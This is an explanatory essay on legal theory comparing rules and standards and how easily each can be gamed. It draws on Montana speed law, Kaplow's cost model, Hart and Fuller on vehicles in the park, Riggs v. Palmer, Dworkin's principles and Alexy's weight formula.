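# Rules and standards in law, and how well each resists gaming

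## What rules and standards are, and what it means to game them

Rules and standards are the two main forms of legal command. To limit fast driving, a legislature can adopt a rule that forbids people to drive above 55 miles per hour, or a standard that forbids them to drive at an excessive speed. Lawyers and economists have argued over which form to use in nearly every field of law, from taxes and banking to contracts and accounting. One recurring worry is that people who know exactly what a rule forbids also know exactly what it allows, and that some of them will arrange their affairs to take advantage of this.

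The two speed laws are an example from Louis Kaplow, a Harvard legal economist. His 1992 article "Rules versus Standards" distinguishes the two forms by how much of the law's content is settled before people act (*ex ante*) and how much afterwards (*ex post*). With the 55-mile limit, the legislature has done nearly all the work before anyone drives, and a traffic court only has to find out how fast the car was going. With "excessive speed", the court must also decide what speed would have been excessive on that road and in that weather. Kaplow built a theory of costs on this difference, but the definition doesn't depend on that theory. It also doesn't depend on how strict the law is, since a legislature can set a limit at 20 or at 120.

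Montana has regulated daytime speed with both a rule and a standard. The state abolished its numerical daytime limit in 1995, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all*, leaving drivers with a duty to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper". In March 1996 a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko for eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour, on a dry, narrow, hilly and almost empty road, and ticketed him. Two juries convicted him, but the Montana Supreme Court reversed in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). The officer thought 85 was unreasonable but had no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. When the judges pressed the state's Attorney General, the answer was "I cannot give you a number". About 190 officers each had to weigh traffic, brakes, gradient, surface and visibility, with no guidance on how much any of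 these counted.

The court held the speed provision void for vagueness. Under that doctrine, a criminal law is unconstitutional if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and juries to decide that case by case. *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (Deseret News, 1998) reports that the vote was four to three. The ruling only barred the state from punishing people for speed alone without specifying a speed limit. Prosecutors could still charge reckless or careless driving, offences that are also standards.

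### Mixtures and presumptions

Most laws fall somewhere between a pure rule and a pure standard. Montana's legislature returned to numerical speed limits, and the state's current law, *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* in the Montana Code Annotated (2023), has a rule that caps speed at 80 miles per hour on rural interstates and 70 by day on most other highways. Below those limits it applies a standard, requiring drivers to slow to whatever speed is "reasonable and prudent" for the traffic, weather and visibility.

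The mixture can also arise later, when an adjudicator (whoever applies a norm to a case) interprets the law. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), compares two American provisions on insider trading. One uses bright lines, or precise boundaries, such as "six months" and "10 per centum"; the other forbids any "device or artifice to defraud". Schauer considers whether judges make such provisions more alike over time, by building small rules inside the open one and making exceptions to the rigid one. He hopes this is false, because if it were true, lawmakers could no longer choose how tightly to bind the people who apply their laws. But since it is possible, a law's text alone may not show whether it works as a rule or a standard.

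California's speed law shows a third arrangement, the presumptive rule, which applies unless there is good reason to depart from it. The underlying norm is a standard that no one may drive faster than is reasonable or prudent. The state also posts "prima facie" limits, which determine the burden of proof under section 22351 of the California Vehicle Code. Driving below the posted limit is lawful unless someone clearly proves that the speed was unsafe, while driving above it is unlawful unless the driver shows that the speed was safe in the conditions at the time. In ordinary cases, this burden of proof will decide the outcome.

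Schauer thinks American judges treat most legal rules in roughly this way. They follow the result the rule indicates unless they see a reason of great strength against it, and they look for such a reason only with a quick "peek" behind the rule, well short of a full inquiry. Several slightly wrong results survive the peek, and in Schauer's view their survival is the evidence that the rules have force of their own. (Ronald Dworkin's "principles", legal reasons that have weight and can be outweighed, are a different kind of norm again.)

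### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

According to Schauer, even a sound rule can produce wrong results because every rule is a generalization with a justification behind it. A state that wants responsible drivers, for example, might set the driving age at sixteen, knowing that some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and many adults drive badly. A rule is over-inclusive when it prohibits conduct its purpose would allow, and under-inclusive when it permits conduct its purpose would forbid.

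A sensible person using a rule of thumb would drop it in such cases. For Schauer, a generalization becomes a rule when decision-makers *entrench* it, treating its words as a reason for deciding even where following them clearly doesn't serve the rule's justification. His example of full entrenchment is *United States v. Locke*, in which a badly drafted statute required a filing "before December 31". The claimants filed on December 31 and lost because the Supreme Court applied the deadline as written.

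Schauer's other illustration is a restaurant with a sign reading "No dogs allowed". The sign is over-inclusive because it excludes a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it doesn't exclude a bear. Officials can correct over-inclusion more easily. An official who admits the guide dog merely declines to apply the prohibition, while one who ejects the bear extends it to something its author never mentioned, which is a larger assertion of power. Schauer adds that this is only a tendency, and that it depends on how strongly we presume that lawmakers who name some things mean to leave out the rest. A loophole, a gap between what a norm's words allow and what its purpose would allow, is a case of under-inclusion, so adjudicators have more reason to hesitate before closing one than before correcting over-inclusion.

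### Vehicles in the park

The best-known exchange on legal interpretation in English concerned how far a rule's wording can depart from its purpose. In 1958 the Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. An ordinary car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, and that judges make fresh choices only in the penumbra.

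In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958) denied that words alone could fix even the core of a rule. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and neighbours who think it an eyesore invoke the rule against vehicles. Fuller thought nobody could say whether the truck was in the core or the penumbra without asking what the rule was for. Cars seem an easy case only because any likely purpose, whether quiet or pedestrian safety, would exclude them.

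In Fuller's second example, a statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station, and the police arrest two men. One is a passenger who nodded off sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but has not yet fallen asleep. Read literally, the statute applies to the passenger but not to the man with the blanket, which is the reverse of what its drafters evidently intended.

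Half a century later, Schauer (2008) revisited the dispute in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* and found that both men had overreached. The truck is an imperfect example because a truck fixed to a pedestal is arguably no longer a vehicle, whereas the passenger was undeniably asleep. Fuller's examples also work against his own theory of language. The truck raises a problem only because it *is* a vehicle; if the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, no one would have thought of the rule. Words therefore carry meaning apart from the purpose of the rule they appear in. This seems right, and gaming depends on it, because if a rule's wording always matched its purpose, nobody could use the wording to evade the purpose.

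Schauer thinks Hart was wrong to suppose, in his later work, that every legal rule carries an open-ended "unless" clause that always lets judges add an exception. Some legal systems accept an occasional bad result so that judges and police can't rewrite rules. On a separate question, Hart conceded in 1983 that a legal system could define the core of a rule by its purpose instead of its language. If so, how easily people can game a rule depends partly on how adjudicators usually interpret it. A judge who reads "sleep" literally would let the man with the blanket go, while one who reads it as Fuller suggested, to cover settling down for the night, would fine him.

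Careful drafting narrows the gap between a rule's words and its purpose but cannot close it. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used "open texture" for the possibility that even a perfectly clear term will become vague when something unforeseen happens. J.L. Austin's example was a goldfinch that meets every known test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. Many lawyers use "open texture" to mean vagueness, but Schauer objects that a term like "reasonable speed" is vague from the day it is enacted, whereas open texture is a risk for terms that start out clear. He also distinguishes the failure of language from the failure of law, as in the station example, where the words were clear but applying them gave a silly result.

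### Precision and complexity

A precise law can be short, though people often speak as if precise laws were long and vague ones short. Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) shows this with three possible laws on when an airline pilot must stop flying. The first grounds every pilot at sixty, as the American aviation regulator then did. The second grounds any pilot who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. The third grounds pilots according to tables that combine age, experience, hours flown, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

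The age limit and the tables are both precise, but the age limit is a single short rule while the tables would fill a manual. The unreasonable-risk standard is as short as the age limit, but applying it properly may take as many separate inquiries as the tables list. Diver therefore splits precision into three qualities. A law is *transparent* if its words have well-defined meanings that its audience shares, *accessible* if people can apply it without excessive effort, and *congruent* if it produces the results the policymaker wanted. A law that barred anyone whose surname ends in a vowel from flying would be transparent but not congruent, because surnames have no bearing on safety.

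Improving one quality tends to damage another. Suppose the regulator keeps the age limit but exempts fit pilots over sixty. Exempting the "reasonably healthy" brings back the vagueness, while exempting those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes tests the wrong thing. The regulator in fact refused all exemptions. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explained the refusal on the grounds that grounding some capable pilots did little harm compared with an air crash, and that no medical test could yet reliably identify which pilots were fit to fly.

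Diver's pilots show that a law can fit its purpose poorly without being easy to game, though he was not writing about gaming. The age limit fits badly in both directions, but nobody can avoid turning sixty. The tables fit better, but pilots can change some of the measurements they use. A pilot who loses weight to stay within the tables may become safer, which is their purpose. A pilot who rests for two days before the blood-pressure reading and then returns to old habits has lowered the reading without reducing the risk.

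### Gaming

Gaming a norm means arranging one's conduct to satisfy its words while defeating its purpose. Fuller's man with the blanket would be gaming the statute if he learned that it bans only sleeping in the station and lay awake on the bench all night, every night, while tired passengers stood.

Gaming differs from an honest mistake because the gamer arranges his conduct to exploit the law. Stanko testified that he believed he was driving safely at 85; if he was wrong, he misjudged a standard. Gaming also differs from a plain violation, such as that of a pilot who breaks the age limit and hides the breach by forging a birth certificate. Diver argues that precision helps against people like that pilot, since clear rules are easier to enforce and so discourage costly efforts at evasion and concealment. But a gamer has complied with the words of the rule and may have nothing to conceal.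 Greater precision could therefore reduce violations and increase gaming, so evidence about one should not be treated as evidence about the other.

Planning that the law is meant to permit is harder to distinguish from gaming, because both involve reading the wording carefully. American securities regulators published a safe harbour, a precisely described course of conduct that the law treats as compliant, for people reselling unregistered securities. The Administrative Conference of the United States describes five objective criteria, including length of ownership. An investor who waits out the required period before selling has done what the regulators invited. Driving at the speed limit on a clear day isn't underhand either, though a limit may change how people think about their speed. The writer Walter Kirn, quoted in Reason's *I Can't Drive 65*, recalled driving more attentively under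 Montana's vague law and then treating the new limit of 75 "as a new minimum". This is one man's memory, and any driving above 75 was a violation, not gaming.

People can use a legal permission as intended or game it. The Montana Code Annotated lets drivers on two-lane roads exceed the speed limit by ten miles per hour to overtake in a marked passing zone. Two friends could cross the state in convoy, overtaking each other in every such zone so as to travel faster. They would arguably keep to the wording of the allowance, but they would defeat its purpose. To stop them, an officer would probably have to rely on the standard in the same section, the duty to drive prudently.

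All this assumes that we know the rule's purpose, and often we do not. Someone who rides a silent electric scooter through the park has found a loophole if the park rule is meant for safety, but only a harmless gap if it is meant to preserve quiet. People accused of gaming a rule can usually reply that the legislature drew the line there deliberately, and sometimes they are right.

The wording of a standard seems hard to exploit, since it more or less restates the standard's purpose. No one can drive at an unreasonable speed while keeping to a reasonable one. But somebody has to apply the words, and Diver points out that a vague norm can be over- or under-inclusive in application, because vague words are easily misinterpreted. People who cannot exploit the text may still be able to exploit the adjudicator, by controlling the facts or by arguing better than the other side. Drivers who aren't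 trying to game the standard have to guess what speed is reasonable, as Stanko did. Choosing between a rule and a standard therefore means comparing how much each leaves for a determined person to exploit, and how much the less exploitable form would burden everyone else.

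## The costs of deciding the law's content before or after people act

Economists have mostly studied the burden that rules and standards place on everyone, not just on people who game them. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated the precision of a law as a choice with costs on both sides, and Diver loosely adapted their classification of those costs for administrative agencies. Diver's version asks lawmakers to consider how a more precise law would change four things: how many people comply, how often the law covers conduct it shouldn't or misses conduct it should cover, what the law costs to make, and what it costs to apply. Precision usually makes a law more expensive to write and cheaper to apply. Its effect on errors is less predictable, because it replaces adjudicators' errors in applying vague words with drafters' errors in choosing exact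 ones.

### Three stages

Kaplow credits both of these earlier analyses. His 1992 article classified the costs by when they arise and who bears them. His later survey, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), gives the example of a ban on releasing hazardous substances into the water supply. A rule would list the forbidden substances, while a standard would forbid releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide afterwards which ones those are.

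The first stage is promulgation, when the lawmaker issues the law. A legislature has to find out which chemicals are dangerous and in what quantities before it can write the list, but it needs little more than the phrase to write the standard.

At the second stage, people decide how to act. A workshop with a drum of used solvent can guess whether pouring it away is legal, or it can pay for advice. An adviser can look up the solvent under the rule, but under the standard has to predict what a court would decide, and may need a toxicologist's help.

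In the last stage, enforcement, a court applying the rule only has to find out what was in the drum. A court applying the standard also has to decide whether that chemical is hazardous, because the legislature put off that question.

### When the rule is cheaper

Suppose everyone takes advice under either form, and the court would end up with the same list the legislature would have written. People then learn the same thing and behave in the same way, so the two forms differ only in cost. Call the extra cost of drafting the rule P. If n people each pay a more for advice under the standard, and m cases each cost e more to decide, the rule is cheaper when

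P < n·a + m·e

Suppose the rule costs $2 million more to draft than the standard, but under the standard advice costs $400 more per person and each court case costs $20,000 more. If 4,000 people need advice and 50 cases reach court, the standard adds $1.6 million in advice and $1 million in court costs, so the rule is cheaper by $600,000. If only 200 people need advice and three cases reach court, the standard adds just $140,000, so it is cheaper by $1.86 million. With 80 people seeking advice for every case, as in the first example, the two cost the same at a little over 3,000 people and about 38 cases.

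Kaplow's frequency argument is that the choice between a rule and a standard depends on how often the same question comes up. A legislature works out the content of a rule once, while people and courts have to work out what a standard means each time they apply it. A particular question may come up rarely even under a law that applies every day. Negligence law governs many road accidents, for example, but a collision involving black ice, a cargo bicycle and a badly parked van may happen only once, so deciding in advance who would be at fault is not worth much effort.

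But people don't always take advice. Suppose that it costs $100 under the rule and $500 under the standard, which keeps the difference at $400. A workshop that would gain more than $500 from knowing the law will buy advice under both forms, as everyone did above. One that would gain less than $100 will buy it under neither and will guess instead. If workshops like this guess the same way under both forms, the cost of advice no longer affects the comparison, and the rule is cheaper only when P < m·e. In the example with 4,000 people and 50 cases, the standard now costs an extra $1 million and the rule an extra $2 million, so the standard is now cheaper. The rule would be cheaper only if there were more than 100 cases.

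In Kaplow's remaining case, people inform themselves only under the rule. Suppose advice is worth $450 to each of the 4,000 workshops, because some would learn that their solvent is dangerous and others that they could stop paying to have a harmless one carted away. They will pay $100 for it but not $500. The rule then costs $2 million to draft and $400,000 in advice. It saves $1 million in court, which would leave the standard well ahead if legal costs were all that mattered. But the workshops also make decisions that are better by $1.8 million, and this puts the rule ahead by $400,000. (Nobody would buy advice only under the standard, since it costs more there.)

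The last calculation treats the value of advice to a workshop as its value to society. Kaplow says this holds in the simplest setting, where people pay for all the harm they cause and courts make no predictable errors. In other settings, people may buy too much advice or too little. For example, a workshop that expects never to pay for poisoning a stream has little reason to find out whether its solvent is poisonous.

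Some of Diver's observations about American agencies fit the frequency argument. Among four agencies whose penalties he studied, the mine safety regulator had the most cases and also the most transparent penalty standard, though four is a small sample and the agencies differed in other ways. Criminal law similarly tends to define offences precisely and leave punishments open. Everyone has to understand the definition of an offence, while only a few officials apply sentencing law, and only to people already found guilty. Frequency isn't the whole explanation, because Diver also thinks the right punishment depends on so many things that a simple rule would often get it wrong.

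He also shows that P and e are harder to determine than the formula suggests. P includes the cost of reaching agreement as well as of research. A large legislature whose members disagree about pollution may easily agree on the word "hazardous" but find it impossible to agree on a list of what it covers, so it may adopt a standard even where a rule would save the public money. A crude rule, meanwhile, attracts requests for exemptions. If half the country's older pilots petitioned to keep flying after sixty, the regulator would have to examine their health one by one, and much of the saving from the age limit would disappear.

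### Precedent

The frequency argument is weaker where courts follow their earlier decisions. Once a court has held that a certain solvent is hazardous, and later courts treat the holding as binding, the next workshop's adviser can look the solvent up. The statute's wording is the same, but for that solvent it has become a rule under Kaplow's definition, which depends on how much of the law's content people can find out before they act, wherever they find it. He gives the example of a government study that ranks substances by danger. If everyone knows that courts will rely on the study, a law against releasing "hazardous substances" works almost exactly like a list of banned substances.

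Leaving the law's content to precedent lets the legislature put off the work of deciding it, and avoid that work altogether if the question never arises. But anyone who acts before the first decision has no guidance, and later decisions help only if other people can use them. The juries that convicted Rudy Stanko did not state a speed that the next driver could have relied on, and a private settlement does not resolve the question for anyone but the parties.

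It's tempting to conclude that a court can do for $20,000 what costs a legislature $2 million. Usually it can't. The parties to a lawsuit spend what their own dispute is worth to them, and two sides arguing over one drum of solvent have no reason to pay for research that would mainly help the other 3,999 workshops. Either the court spends far more than the case seems to justify, or it makes a rule for everyone on thin evidence. (Courts can also soften such rules again later, so a standard that has hardened may not stay hard.)

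### Simple rules and complex standards

Kaplow separates the choice of how much detail the law should take into account from the choice of whether to settle that detail before or after people act. He thinks the common view that rules are crude and standards are sensitive to circumstances confuses the two. Someone who compares a simple rule with a complex standard changes both at once, and may credit the standard with an advantage that comes from the detail.

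Diver's example of pilots illustrates the point. If a panel of doctors would apply the unreasonable-risk standard by weighing each pilot's eyesight, heart and experience, the proper comparison is with a table of those factors that the regulator could have written beforehand. The age limit looks clumsy beside such a panel because it leaves those factors out. If the panel is busy and in practice grounds everyone over sixty, the standard is as crude as the age limit and harder to predict.

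Kaplow finds it implausible that adjudicators consider everything a standard would let them consider. In a negligence case over a modest sum, nobody commissions a series of expert studies. Tax codes and many safety regulations, which are mostly rules, draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked what tax or precautions would be appropriate.

Detailed rules may also burden people less than their length suggests. Kaplow gives the example of complicated rules on which roads lorries may use when carrying dangerous materials. Most drivers never carry such materials and can ignore the rules. The drivers whose choice of road matters are the few who carry them every week, and they will learn the rules. Widespread ignorance of a law is therefore weak evidence that the law is too complex. Heavy spending on compliance doesn't prove it either, since people may spend the money because the law's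 distinctions matter to what they do.

Kaplow is right that the comparison should hold detail constant, but in practice a lawmaker can do this only up to a point. A table of pilots' measurements has to cover combinations that no pilot may ever have, while the panel only has to deal with the pilots who appear before it. The regulator drawing up the table will also fail to foresee some facts that would matter to the panel. Under a standard, the panel can consider those facts when they arise, but a rule may omit them however much is spent on drafting it.

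### When only the firms know their costs

A regulator may also not know what compliance would cost firms, even though the firms do. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) presents a model in which a standard helps the regulator learn about these costs. Its example is bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its creditors lose anything. More capital makes the whole financial system safer, but each bank bears the cost of its own capital and ignores the benefit to others. The regulator knows the benefit but not how many banks could raise capital cheaply, and it must set one requirement for all of them.

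If the regulator uses a rule, it has to guess whether to set a high or a low capital requirement. If it uses a standard, it tells banks to take "due care", watches what they do, and sets the requirement afterwards. Banks that can raise capital cheaply tend to do so early, partly because each takes its own low costs as a sign that other banks' costs are also low and that a high requirement is coming. Banks with high costs expect the opposite and wait. The regulator can then count how many banks raised capital early.

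Getting this information is costly in the model because some banks raise capital that they turn out not to need, while others wait and have to catch up. In the worked example, high capital at one bank is worth 0.5 to the rest of society. It costs a low-cost bank 0.1 and a high-cost bank 1, and changing course later costs either kind of bank another 0.05. The share of low-cost banks is equally likely to be any value from zero to one.

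A rule requiring high capital would cost an average of 0.55 per bank, for a benefit of 0.5, so the best rule requires nothing extra and is worth zero. Under the standard, the regulator demands high capital only if more than 55 per cent of banks have already raised it. If 80 per cent have, the gain is 0.21 per bank after the rest pay to catch up. If only 30 per cent have, the regulator sets the low requirement, and the loss is 0.015 per bank, which is what the early movers spend on reversing course. Averaged over all possibilities, the standard is worth 0.076 per bank. That falls to 0.046 if the regulator starts out fairly sure that about half the banks have low costs, because it then has less to learn.

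The advantage depends on banks being able to change course cheaply. If reversing costs more than 0.1, low-cost banks that have raised their capital will keep it whatever the regulator does, since reversing would cost more than it saved. The regulator then has no reason to impose a high requirement on the others. The banks foresee this, so none of them raises capital and the regulator learns nothing.

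So far no single bank has been large enough to affect the result, but Kotowski and colleagues also consider one big bank, which has a reason to act as though its costs were high. If the regulator set a low requirement whenever it saw low capital, a bank with low costs would hold low capital too. The problem is worst when catching up is expensive. Suppose high capital is worth 0.75 to society and would cost the bank 0.1, but raising it late would cost a further 0.7. The bank holds low capital and waits. Forcing it to catch up would now cost 0.8 for a benefit of 0.75, so a regulator that cares about total welfare doesn't do it. A rule announced at the start would have secured a net gain of 0.65.

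A standard can still work when it applies to a large firm. For some intermediate costs of changing course, the big bank starts with high capital because it fears a strict requirement otherwise. The regulator then sets a lenient one, and the bank reduces its capital only if its costs really are high, which is what the regulator wanted. Still, the model shows that a big bank can exploit a standard like "due care", whose wording leaves no loophole, by influencing what the regulator later decides it requires.

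Kotowski and colleagues describe rules as immune to this kind of posturing, which is true in their model because the bank cannot change a requirement that the regulator has already fixed. But they also assume perfect enforcement, and a bank in their model cannot hold something that counts as capital under the rule but fails to absorb losses in a crisis. They acknowledge that this leaves out the avoidance of rules, which Weisbach wrote about in 1999.

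### Conduct as a fixed quantity

Kaplow's basic model also leaves out gaming. It takes the mix of conduct as given, so the law affects whether workshops pour their solvents away but not which solvents they use. No workshop in the model checks the list for solvents the legislature left out.

Suppose the legislature leaves one solvent off the list because only three of the 4,000 workshops use it. Each of the three does $10,000 of harm, and testing the solvent would cost $200,000, so the frequency argument supports the omission. But if the solvent cleans as well as the forbidden ones, the other 3,997 workshops can switch to it, raising the harm from $30,000 to $40 million. Weisbach's objection to the frequency argument is that conduct that was rare when the legislature wrote the rule can become common because of the rule. Cheap advice about the rule, an advantage when people want to comply,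 also helps them learn about the omission.

Kaplow notes in his 1997 survey that taxpayers devise complicated schemes to get around simple commands, and that one reason people may spend too much on learning the law is that the information can help them circumvent sanctions. He suggests that complexity may be unavoidable in such a setting, and that a more complex law could even save money if it discouraged the schemes. But if the legislature has to amend the list each time workshops find another omission, it pays P more than once.

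## Rules that decide a case and principles that carry weight

A law may ban a list of solvents or ban any that are "hazardous". Either way, once a court finds that the ban covers a solvent, the workshop that dumped it has broken the law. A legal principle does not settle a case even when it applies, because it is only one reason among others. In *The Model of Rules*, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) argued that this makes principles a different kind of norm from rules.

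According to Dworkin, a valid rule dictates the result whenever the facts meet its conditions. If a statute makes a will invalid unless two witnesses sign it, a will signed by only one witness is invalid. If two rules require opposite results, at least one of them has to change. A principle such as "no man may profit from his own wrong" counts in favour of a result without dictating it, so other considerations can outweigh it in one case and it can still count in the next. In many places, for example, a trespasser who occupies someone else's land for long enough becomes its owner and so profits from a wrong, but the principle remains part of the law.

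Most standards count as rules under Dworkin's distinction between rules and principles. A law that invalidates "unreasonable" restraints of trade is a rule for him, since every restraint that a court finds unreasonable is invalid, whatever else can be said for it. By contrast, the statement that courts refuse to enforce unjust bargains is only a principle, because a court might enforce one if it had no other way to protect an innocent third party. Jeremy Waldron's *Back to Principles* (2025) adds that a standard has an official text, such as the American constitution's ban on cruel punishments, whereas nobody enacts a principle, and lawyers may state it in many ways.

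### The murdering heir

Dworkin's best-known example is an inheritance case from New York. Francis Palmer, a farmer, made a will in 1880 that left small legacies to two of his daughters and nearly everything else to his grandson Elmer, who lived with him and knew what the will said. In 1882 Palmer showed signs of changing his mind, and Elmer, then sixteen, poisoned him. A jury convicted Elmer of second-degree murder. The daughters sued to stop him from inheriting, but the lower courts ruled for Elmer because the will was valid and no statute disinherited murderers.

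Elmer had plainly violated the criminal law, but his use of the law of wills was closer to gaming. The will met every statutory condition, and he killed his grandfather so that it would stay in force. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), the state's highest court reversed. Judge Robert Earl conceded that the statutes, read literally, "give this property to the murderer", but offered two grounds for not reading them that way.

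Earl argued first from interpretation, saying that a judge should imagine asking the lawmakers whether they had meant to cover the case. He could not believe they had meant to reward a murderer. He cited a law in Bologna that severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets but did not apply to a barber who opened a patient's vein there. He also argued that "general, fundamental maxims of the common law" limit all laws and contracts, and that under these maxims nobody may acquire property by his own crime.

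Judge Gray dissented. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' account, *Riggs v. Palmer*, he held that the legislature had settled exactly how people could make, alter and revoke wills, and had left the courts no room to add to its rules. He also thought that taking away the inheritance would punish Elmer a second time. Earl answered that the court took nothing from Elmer and only prevented him from gaining property by the murder.

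Dworkin's reading depends on the maxims. If Earl had relied on interpretation alone, *Riggs* would resemble Fuller's example of the man with the blanket, where a judge reads a statute in light of its purpose and needs no outside principle to outweigh it. Since Earl used both grounds, the case is weaker evidence for Dworkin than its fame suggests, but it does show how a principle can put a clear case in doubt. Waldron notes that *Riggs* would have been easy without the maxim, because the will was valid and the criminal law did not require Elmer to forfeit anything. He adds that the dissent also had principles behind it, namely that courts should apply statutes as written so that people can rely on them, and that the law should specify punishments explicitly.

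Judges disagreed about how much weight to give the maxim. Earl declined to follow a North Carolina decision that let a woman convicted as an accessory to her husband's murder keep her widow's share of his estate. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts, which draws on a history of the case by William Meyer, most American courts at first rejected *Riggs* as judicial overreach.

### Whether rules have weight too

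The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected in *Legal Principles and the Limits of Law* (1972) that rules can also conflict and have weight. Dworkin's *Social Rules and Legal Theory* (1972) reports one of Raz's examples, in which the rule against assault conflicts with the rule permitting assault in self-defence. On Raz's account, a judge weighs the two and always finds self-defence more important. Raz preferred to distinguish rules from principles by how specific an act they require, which is a matter of degree.

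Dworkin replied that an exception to a rule does not conflict with the rule. Suppose a lawyer writes down the rule against assault and all its exceptions. Anyone who commits an assault outside those exceptions is guilty, so if a court rightly acquits him, either the lawyer's summary was wrong or the law has changed. But a summary of the principle about profiting from wrongs would still be correct even if some new consideration let a wrongdoer keep his profit. Dworkin also argued that when courts overturn a rule, they weigh the principles for keeping it, including respect for precedent, against the principles for changing it, and do not weigh the rule itself.

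In the *Postscript* to a later edition of *The Concept of Law*, H.L.A. Hart used *Riggs* against Dworkin. If the maxim could defeat the statute on wills, meeting the statute's conditions did not dictate the result. Whether the maxim defeated the statute or only the principle behind it, the rule failed to decide a case that its terms covered. Hart proposed a distinction of degree between "near-conclusive" rules, which settle all but a few of the cases they cover, and principles, which often fail to settle a case.

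Dworkin could answer that the statute had always contained an unwritten exception for murderers. But if rules can have exceptions that nobody has yet stated, no lawyer can know that a list of them is complete, and the test of the full summary no longer separates rules from principles in practice. Hart's version seems better, and it also fits Schauer's observation that American judges briefly consider the reasons behind most rules before applying them. Someone planning to exploit a rule needs to know how often judges do this and how bad a result has to be before they depart from the rule, and both are matters of degree.

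Dworkin used the distinction between rules and principles as part of a larger argument against Hart's theory of law. Hart held that the officials of a legal system share a basic test for what counts as law, which he called the rule of recognition. Dworkin argued that judges treat principles as binding although no such test identifies them. In 1972 he said that this argument could hold even if the distinction failed. The distinction does not depend on the argument either. Hart's *Postscript* accepts that principles are reasons which other reasons can outweigh, but holds that judges can often identify them by an ordinary test, such as whether earlier courts have consistently relied on them. Gaming depends mainly on how a norm works in a case, which is a separate matter from how it became law.

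### Putting weights into a formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy kept the sharp distinction and tried to say more exactly what weighing involves. For him a rule requires something definite, which people either do or fail to do. A principle is an "optimization requirement": it requires people to realise some value, such as health or free expression, as far as the facts and other norms allow. Two such values often cannot both be realised in full, so a court has to balance them. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, expresses the balance as a formula:

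W(i,j) = (Iᵢ · Wᵢ · Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ · Wⱼ · Rⱼ)

Here *i* is the principle that a government measure infringes and *j* is the principle that the measure serves.

- Iᵢ is how seriously the measure interferes with *i*, and Iⱼ is how seriously *j* would suffer without the measure.
- Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the abstract weights of the two principles, meaning their importance apart from any particular case. The right to life, for example, has more abstract weight than a general freedom to do as one likes.
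- Rᵢ and Rⱼ are how reliable the factual assumptions on each side are.

Alexy scores interference and abstract weight as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). He scores reliability as 1 if the assumptions are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false. The result, W(i,j), is the weight of *i* relative to *j* in the case at hand. If it is above 1, *i* prevails and the measure is unconstitutional. If it is below 1, *j* prevails. If it is exactly 1, there is a stalemate and the measure stands.

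Germany's Federal Constitutional Court once decided whether the state could make tobacco companies print health warnings. It considered the warnings a light interference with the companies' freedom to trade, and the risks of smoking serious. With equal abstract weights and certain facts, the formula gives (1 · 1 · 1) / (4 · 1 · 1) = ¼, so the warnings stand. A total ban on tobacco would be a serious interference. The result would be 4/4 = 1, a stalemate, and the ban would survive. But if the companies persuaded the court that the ban would only plausibly improve health, because smokers might turn to smuggled cigarettes, Rⱼ would fall to ½, the result would rise to 4 / (4 · ½) = 2, and the ban would be unconstitutional.

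The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that no rational standards exist for this kind of weighing, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. Alexy answers with a case about *Titanic*, a satirical magazine that called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks in damages. The Constitutional Court regarded damages as a serious interference with free expression. It thought "born Murderer" did the officer moderate harm at most, because the magazine had printed it among similar jokes about other people, including the federal president as a "born Citizen", so that insult did not justify damages. The court allowed damages for "cripple" because the word seriously humiliated him. Other judges might have graded the insults differently, but the court gave reasons that they could dispute, so its weighing was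 not arbitrary in Habermas's sense.

The numbers are harder to defend than the reasons. If a case turns only on the two interferences, the numbers hardly matter, because the more serious interference wins on any scale that ranks "serious" above "moderate" and "moderate" above "light". Once a court multiplies scores, the choice of scale can decide the case, even if every judgement about the case stays the same. Suppose a measure seriously interferes with a principle of light abstract weight in order to prevent moderate harm to a principle of moderate abstract weight, and all the facts are certain. Alexy's scale gives (4 · 1) / (2 · 2) = 1, a stalemate. If "serious" scored 3, the result would be ¾ and the measure would prevail. If it scored 5, the result would be 1¼ and the measure would fall.

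Thomas Riehm also criticises the scale as opaque and the method as mathematically flawed. Alexy himself says that courts cannot measure such things exactly and that the numbers only illustrate the structure of an argument. Used this way, the formula helpfully lists the judgments a court has to make and defend, but its answers are no more precise than those judgments.

### Logics in which reasons can lose

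Dworkin called the difference between rules and principles a logical one, but Wang points out in *Principles As Ideal Ought* that he never set out the logic precisely. Later writers did so with defeasible reasoning, in which a new premise can defeat a conclusion that followed without it. In the philosopher John Horty's models, norms are defaults, and some have priority over others. One default might hold that the beneficiary of a valid will inherits, and another that a beneficiary who murdered the testator does not. Both apply to Elmer, and he loses if the default about murderers has priority. The default about valid wills remains in place for later cases.

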